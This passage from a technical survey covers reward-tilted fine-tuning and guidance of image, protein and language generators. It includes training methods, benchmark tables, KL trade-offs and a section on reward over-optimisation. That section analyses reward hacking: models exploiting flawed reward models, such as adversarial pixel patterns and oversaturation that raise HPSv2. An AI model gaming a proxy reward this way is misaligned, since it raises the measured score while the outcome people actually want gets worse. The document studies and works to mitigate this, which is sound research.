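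They fix this by training with the noise schedule that makes the output independent of the starting point. They prove that this is the only schedule in the family that trains a model to produce p* whichever sampler is used. After training, the network gives the true score of p*_t at every noise level, so users can go back to a fast deterministic sampler.

Adjoint matching, their training method, repeats three steps:

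1. Generate outputs from the current policy with this schedule.
2. Compute λ∇r at each output, and carry it back along the path to every noise level by differentiating the base sampler's steps.
3. Fit the policy's change of drift at each noisy sample to g² times the gradient carried back to that sample, with squared error as the loss.

The exact gradient of the objective also includes terms with derivatives of the policy's own change to the drift. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so adjoint matching leaves them out, which saves computation and can reduce noise. The optimal policy is still the only stationary point of the loss.

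Carrying the gradient back from one output is similar to one-sample guidance, but the output comes from the policy instead of the base model. In the Gaussian example with reward −(x − 3)²/2, at x = 0 and the halfway noise level, one-sample guidance averages 2.12 instead of the exact 1.41, because its clean samples come from the base model and have an average reward gradient of 3. Under the optimal policy, the clean samples average 1, so the average gradient is 2, and carrying it back gives 2/√2, or 1.41. Training can remove the bias because the policy learns to produce samples that already reflect the reward weighting.

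Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a text-to-image flow model at 512 by 512 resolution, with ImageReward as the reward. Each method had roughly the same running time. The table shows results for 1,000 test prompts with deterministic sampling. None of the three measures was the training reward. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images from the same prompt.

| Training method | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
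|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

ReFL and DRaFT-1 follow the reward's gradient without a KL term, and users have to stop training before quality declines. At similar HPSv2 scores, adjoint matching at λ = 12,500 keeps much more diversity than DRaFT-1. Lowering λ to 1,000 increases diversity somewhat and slightly worsens the other scores, as expected from the theory.

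### Other ways to learn the tilt

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that adjoint matching, ReFL, DRaFT and many policy-gradient methods minimise versions of one loss:

‖s_q(x,t) − ∇ log p_t(x) − γ_t G_t(x)‖².

Here s_q is the policy's score, G_t is an estimate of ∇V_t, and γ_t weights that estimate at each noise level. Many methods also penalise departures from the previous round's policy. The loss does not cover Diffusion-DPO.

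The methods differ mainly in G_t, and the choices are familiar from guidance. The reward gradient at the predicted clean image is badly biased at high noise. Estimates that use only the rewards of finished runs avoid this bias but have very high variance at low noise. Existing methods tend to reduce γ_t where their estimate is poor. Lee and colleagues instead improve the estimate, for example by generating more continuations at the noise levels that matter most.

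For GenEval, those are the high noise levels, where the content of a picture takes shape. With extra continuations at those levels, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute used by TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier method. But GenEval was also the training reward, and Lee and colleagues took TempFlow-GRPO's results from its published graph instead of rerunning it.

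A method that needs no reward gradient comes from Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*. It divides the tilt into N small ones of strength λ/N and trains a new network for each. For a small tilt, the soft value is close to λ/N times the expected reward, so the change in score is approximately

(λ/N) (a_t/σ_t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t).

Each stage has an error of order 1/N². The covariance is taken under the previous stage's distribution, so each network generates the training samples for the next one.

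Pachebat and colleagues test the method only on a two-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions, which the correct tilt moves upwards by 2. Their results do not support their conclusion that the method recovers the target. With 20, 50, 100 and 200 stages, the mean squared error of the mean was 1.67, 2.20, 2.16 and 1.59. A model that had not moved would have an error of 4, or 2 if the measure averages over the two coordinates. The negative log-likelihood was between 6.3 and 7.2, whereas a perfect model would score about 2.8. One possible cause is that they estimate each covariance from a single sample, which makes the estimate very noisy.

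Training can also change the generator's starting noise while the generator itself stays frozen. A deterministic generator samples from p* if this noise is suitably tilted. Ψ-Sampler searches for such noise during sampling, while *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small second network to produce it. For images, this network has about 14 million parameters, compared with 600 million in one of the generators tested.

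Noise policy optimisation needs only reward values. It suits models that generate an output in one to five steps, where ordinary policy gradients are hard to apply because a deterministic step has no probability density.

### Sampling and training compared

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation up front, but *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the finished model then needs no extra computation per sample. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* points out that developers must repeat the training for every model, reward and version. A frozen-model sampler avoids this training but adds computation each time it runs. In Best-of-N Guidance, for instance, Kim and colleagues put the added computation at NK(D + R), where N is the number of particles, K is the number of guided steps, and D and R are the computation needed to decode and rate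 an image.

Shin and colleagues ran both approaches with the same generators and rewards. ReNO and ZeNO search for good starting noise separately for each output, ReNO with reward gradients and ZeNO without. Best-of-n used 32 images, 64 texts or 256 proteins. The rewards were an aesthetic score for images, the probability that a text is about a given topic, and a measure that favours varied protein structures.

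| Method | Image reward | Seconds | Text reward | Seconds | Protein reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.85 | 0.07 |
| Best-of-n | 6.57 | 2.51 | 0.96 | 5.87 | −0.29 | 17.71 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 2.42 | – | – | – | – |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 30.78 | 0.54 | 38.41 | −0.73 | 22.72 |
| Trained noise policy | 6.46 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

On images and text, simple best-of-n still had the highest reward, but the trained policy came close and was at least 16 times as fast as any of the searches. On proteins, the policy moved much further from the base model than best-of-256, which cannot exceed a KL divergence of about 4.5, whereas training has no such limit.

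The table leaves out training time. If the image policy had taken ten hours to train on the same hardware, it would have started to save time over best-of-32 after about 15,000 images. Search therefore makes more sense for someone who wants a few hundred images for one reward, while training makes more sense for a service that uses the same reward for millions of users.

Fine-tuning the generator itself did worse in this study than training the noise policy, which kept much more quality and diversity. Flow-GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, made little or no progress with one-step image generation. With four steps it raised the reward, but ImageReward and diversity fell sharply. On proteins, none of its outputs remained designable, meaning that no amino-acid sequence was likely to fold into them. These results come from the noise policy's developers and cover only generators with very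 few steps, which may be unusually easy to damage.

Sampling with frozen weights can also reduce diversity. Kim and colleagues found that applying Best-of-N Guidance at more noise levels raised the reward but steadily reduced diversity. Any method that comes closer to a strongly tilted p* should have the same effect, because p* itself is narrower than the base model's distribution.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a value network alongside the policy, then uses the network's gradient to guide the trained policy. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, one guided sample matched or beat the best of n unguided ones. Guidance followed by best-of-n gave the highest reward on both models tested. In theory, if a policy already samples from the tilt at strength λ₁, adding an exact guidance term of strength λ₂ produces the tilt at λ₁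 + λ₂, so part of the gain from guidance may come from a stronger tilt.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) combines search and training in the other order. It first uses search to collect varied, high-reward samples, then trains the model to reproduce them, and repeats.

### Different outputs from the same target

If training always reached its optimum, every method with the same λ would produce the same distribution. One obstacle is that the network may be unable to represent p*. The direction of the KL divergence then determines how the trained policy differs from p*. In the two-mode example, p* has 27% of its probability near −4 and 73% near 4. Suppose the policy can only produce a single normal distribution. Minimising KL(q‖p*), as RLHF does, gives roughly N(4.1, 1). This ignores the left mode, but the divergence is only −log 0.73, or 0.31. Minimising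 KL(p*‖q) gives N(2.0, 13.6), which covers both modes but puts much of its probability in the empty gap between them.

Several papers therefore attribute the loss of diversity to minimizing KL(q‖p*), which they call mode-seeking. The direction of the KL is only part of the explanation, because if the policy can represent p*, then p* is the unique optimum in either direction. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that minimizing KL(p*‖q) would cover all the modes but requires samples from p*. A good frozen-model sampler could supply them.

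Even a flexible policy can lose modes during training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out that training uses only the policy's own samples, so the KL penalty cannot correct the policy in regions it no longer samples. If the left mode's probability under the policy falls to one in a million, a run with 64 samples per round will draw a sample from that mode about once every 16,000 rounds.

Policy entropy, a common diagnostic, can fail to reveal a loss of diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) explains that in flow models the noise schedule fixes the randomness of each step, so the policy's entropy stays constant while the finished images become more alike.

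Changing the loss does not necessarily help. Ou, Si and colleagues (*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, 2026) minimise the variance of log(p(x) exp(λ r(x))/q(x)), which is zero only when q = p*. They apply this idea to individual denoising steps and prove that the gradient equals that of KL(q‖p*) when the samples come from the policy itself. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with two versions of the method, which assign the reward to the denoising steps differently. The base model had an HPSv2 score of 0.237 and a diversity of 0.439. The first version ended at 0.272 and 0.367, and the second at 0.282 and 0.292. GRPO, a policy-gradient baseline, ended at 0.268 and 0.322, worse than the first version on both measures.

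The sampler adds errors of its own. With exact scores and infinitely small steps, the deterministic sampler and the schedule used in adjoint matching would produce the same base distribution. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' tests, however, the untrained model had a CLIPScore of 28.32 with the deterministic sampler and 24.15 with the adjoint matching schedule. This gap of 4.17 is larger than the 3.33 gained from the best training method with deterministic sampling throughout. A comparison between a trained policy and a guided frozen model is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same sampler and number of steps.

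## Reward strength and errors in the reward

Sampling exactly from p* also reproduces every mistake in the reward, so reward hacking has two possible causes. First, the sampler can draw from the wrong distribution even when the reward is correct. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse one such failure, in which one-sample guidance overshoots the reward's peak. A better sampler fixes this. Second, if the reward rates some bad outputs highly, p* itself contains too many of them, and a better sampler only produces them more reliably. The damage then depends on λ and on where the reward's errors lie.

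### Measured and true reward as λ grows

The normalising constant Z = E_p[exp(λ r)] depends on λ, and the derivative of its logarithm is the mean reward under the tilt:

d/dλ log Z = E_p[r exp(λ r)] / Z = E_p*[r].

Differentiating again gives

d/dλ E_p*[r] = E_p*[r²] − (E_p*[r])² = Var_p*(r).

As the reward strength increases, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the tilted distribution p*, so it never falls. With base N(0,1) and reward x, the variance stays at 1 and the mean rises without limit. If the reward is bounded, its variance eventually shrinks as p* concentrates on the best outputs, and the mean levels off.

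Now let r_true be the reward the user actually cares about, while the sampler still tilts by the measured reward r. The same calculation gives

d/dλ E_p*[r_true] = Cov_p*(r_true, r).

Raising λ helps only while the two rewards are positively correlated among samples from p* at the current λ. A high correlation among samples from the base model doesn't guarantee this.

The total change has an equally simple form. The tilt weight w = exp(λ r)/Z averages 1 under the base model, so

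E_p*[r_true] − E_p[r_true] = E_p[r_true w] − E_p[r_true] E_p[w] = Cov_p(r_true, w).

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, point out that the right-hand side can be estimated from base samples alone. A developer who can rate some of these samples with a trusted reward can predict the effect of any λ before steering.

### A rare error that takes over

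Suppose the base model has three possible outputs. An ordinary one has probability 0.9, a good one 0.099 and a broken one 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the measured rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The measured reward ranks 99.8% of random pairs of base outputs correctly, since it misranks only pairs with exactly one broken output.

| λ | Share good | Share broken | Mean measured reward | Mean true reward | KL(p*‖p) |
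|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 43% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 20% | 80% | 1.79 | −0.60 | 5.45 |

The mean true reward peaks near λ = 2.8, where the covariance between the true and measured rewards reaches zero. The mean measured reward keeps rising with λ, so it can't be used to detect this peak. Tilting by the true reward would have produced a mean of 0.98 at λ = 6.

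The error on the broken output is 3, so the faulty reward multiplies its weight by exp(3λ) relative to the correct tilt, or about 8,100 at λ = 3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss of true reward depends on the exponential of λ times the error, so a large error can matter even when the output is very rare.

Errors unrelated to quality do much less harm. If r is r_true plus an error that is independent of r_true under the base model, exp(λ r) splits into one factor for r_true and one for the error, so the true reward has the same distribution as it would after tilting by r_true alone. The error only increases the KL divergence from the base model.

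### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, instead. They trained smaller proxy rewards, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold reward. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

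With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone by twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was slower. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

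A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

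*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL budget K grows roughly as

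√min(log M, K).

Raising the budget K beyond what the data can support does not help. Ten times as much data justifies raising K by at most about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The starting value of K depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others, which is unknown for real data.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and computed the tilted distribution over this pool exactly, which avoided sampling error within the pool. The peak gold reward followed a + b√(log M) for both tilting and best-of-n, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across proxies. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted about equally well. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues had humans judge the responses,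 so neither measures the gap between a gold reward and what people want.

### Averaging several rewards

An ensemble tilts the distribution by the average of several rewards. In the three-output example, suppose one reward gives the broken output 2 and two others correctly give it −1. The average is 0, so tilting no longer increases the output's weight, and at λ = 3 its share is 0.03% instead of 12%. If all three rewards give it 2, the average is also 2 and its share remains 12%.

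Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of independently drawn rewards n grows, the true reward under the ensemble's tilt approaches its value under the tilt for the average reward, with an error of order 1/√n. That limiting tilt is correct if the rewards are right on average, but not if they share a bias. Rewards fine-tuned from the same pretrained network often share errors. The constant in the error bound can also be large. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 5, its worst-case value is about 110,000. The paper includes no experiments on ensembles or reward hacking.

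The biases of some image rewards cancel when the rewards are combined. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, complex composition and vivid colours, whereas PickScore favours dim lighting, simple composition and muted colours. Training on an ensemble's preferences gave results in between.

### Calibrated tempering and tilting

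Equal weights are a poor choice if some rewards are much better than others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit the weights to a small set of examples with known correct answers, and include the base model among the things they weight. With one reward, their target is

p(x)^α exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

Raising α above 1 concentrates the distribution on outputs that are likely under the base model, and α = 0 ignores the base probabilities. The reward weight λ can be negative, which helps if the reward is wrong more often than right. If there are several models, each has its own weight. The sampler draws n candidates from the base model and picks one according to the weighted scores. This requires log p(x), so it does not suit diffusion models.

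One experiment used multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures, and a base model that answered 63.4% correctly. The reward was synthetic, with an adjustable accuracy. The team fitted α and λ on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. Following the reward alone gave exactly the reward's accuracy. The calibrated mixture was generally more accurate than either source alone, and it fell back to about the base model's accuracy when the reward carried little information. When the reward's accuracy was below 40%, λ became negative, and the reward was useful again because it indicated which answers to avoid.

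The second experiment combined four small language models on school mathematics problems, with 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column gives the accuracy of whichever simple score did best, and the last column gives the accuracy from always picking the candidate with the highest calibrated score.

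| Model generating the candidates | One sample | Best-of-n | Calibrated sampling | Calibrated, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Calibration adds one to three points over best-of-n for the three weaker models and nothing for Phi-3.5, the strongest. Part of the gain comes from identifying the best judge. When Gemma was the generator, Phi-3.5's weight was 33.9 and the next largest was 10.2.

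Wang and colleagues also calculate the value of diversity for yes-or-no questions with normally distributed scores. If the models are equally good and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth no more than two independent ones. Both experiments used problems whose answers a program could check. Calibrating a reward for beauty or helpfulness would need human ratings, which also contain errors.

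### Adversarial reward gradients

Training a reward network on ordinary images does little to constrain its response to tiny changes in many pixels at once. Suppose the reward's derivative with respect to each of the 786,432 coordinates of a 512 by 512 colour image has magnitude only 0.001. Moving every coordinate by 0.004 in the favourable direction, about one step on an ordinary colour scale, then raises the reward by about 3.1, if the reward is close to linear over that distance. No viewer would notice the change. An accurate base score would counteract it if such patterns are improbable under the base model, but a strong reward gradient can outweigh the base score.

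*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem using image classifiers. Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed only the classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. A classifier trained on noisy images produced recognisable birds, while one trained on clean images did not. In a guided run that failed to draw the requested bird, the clean-image classifier's loss still fell to a low level. Training on noisy images helps because it averages the classifier's response over many nearby images, which smooths out steep, accidental slopes. Shen and colleagues imitate this by averaging the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the predicted clean image.

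Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for the same effect with PickScore. Weak guidance left a picture of a cockatoo in sunglasses almost unchanged, and stronger guidance added artifacts. They then compared methods on 500 prompts with a one-step image generator. The average PickScore was 22.14 without guidance and 22.34 with the Tweedie estimate, though the scene in their example picture did not change meaningfully. Back-propagating through the generator lowered the average to 21.84. The Tweedie result fits the adversarial explanation, but the gain of 0.20 is small, and the back-propagation result shows that using reward gradients can lower the score.

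*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that direct noise optimisation, which repeatedly follows the reward's gradient, raised PickScore on SDXL by adding unnatural fine-grained patterns. The image visibly collapsed over 30 steps.

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the raw reward gradient by training a small guidance network whose gradient is trained to match the score of preferred images. Their method reached a PickScore of 23.08. The REINFORCE estimate and best-of-n avoid the gradient by using only reward values. Neither approach corrects errors in the reward. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image model was trained with a policy-gradient method, which needs no reward gradient, and it also learned to exploit HPSv2. Image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the reward kept rising.

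### Choosing λ

The simplest method is to set a KL budget and raise λ until p* reaches it. The divergence is

KL(p*‖p) = λ E_p*[r] − log Z,

and one can estimate both terms by reweighting base samples. It rises at the rate λ Var_p*(r), so a simple search finds the right λ. In the tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, but stronger tilts need more.

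A KL budget limits the overall change in the distribution but does not limit the harm. In the three-output example, a budget of 1.36 allows the broken output's share to grow from 0.1% to 12%. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe budget for one method does not carry over to another. For methods that optimise the starting noise, *MIRA* (2025) proves that staying close to the original noise does not keep the distribution of images close to the original.

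Developers can instead raise λ until a second reward, which the sampler does not use, stops improving. *Spectral Evolution Search* uses this kind of cross-check to look for reward hacking. The check misses errors that both rewards share, and it can raise false alarms if the two rewards give high scores to different kinds of output, as HPSv2 and PickScore do. Base samples can also miss rare failures. In the three-output example, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 base samples is broken. The covariance formula would then predict a true reward of about 0.98 at λ = 6, but the actual value is −0.60. Rating new outputs drawn at the chosen λ would expose the error at once.

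If the developer can name the harm and measure it, a constraint is more direct. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add a cost c(x), such as a harmfulness rating, and require its average to stay below a limit τ. The best distribution is then

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ(r(x) − μ c(x))),

where the multiplier μ ≥ 0 is the price of a unit of cost. By the same derivation as for the mean reward, the average cost changes with μ at the rate −λ Var_p*(c). It can only fall, so a binary search over reweighted base samples finds the smallest μ that meets the limit. In the three-output example, let the cost be 1 for the broken output and 0 for the others. At λ = 3, a limit of 0.01 gives μ = 0.88, and the mean true reward rises from 0.48 to 0.67. The method sets μ for a given λ, so the developer still has to choose λ.

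Chittepu and colleagues tested it on two language models with 3 billion parameters, using best-of-n to pick the response with the highest r − μc. The calibrated μ, 0.6 for the Llama model, met the cost limit. Smaller values exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed between μ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised reward and cost models. The same result would appear if the cost model were penalising something that has little effect on other judges' ratings.

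The guarantee covers only the average measured cost on prompts like those used for calibration. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalibrating on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values of μ as a precaution. Rare, severe failures can still have little effect on the average. For example, one response in a thousand with a cost of 50 adds only 0.05.
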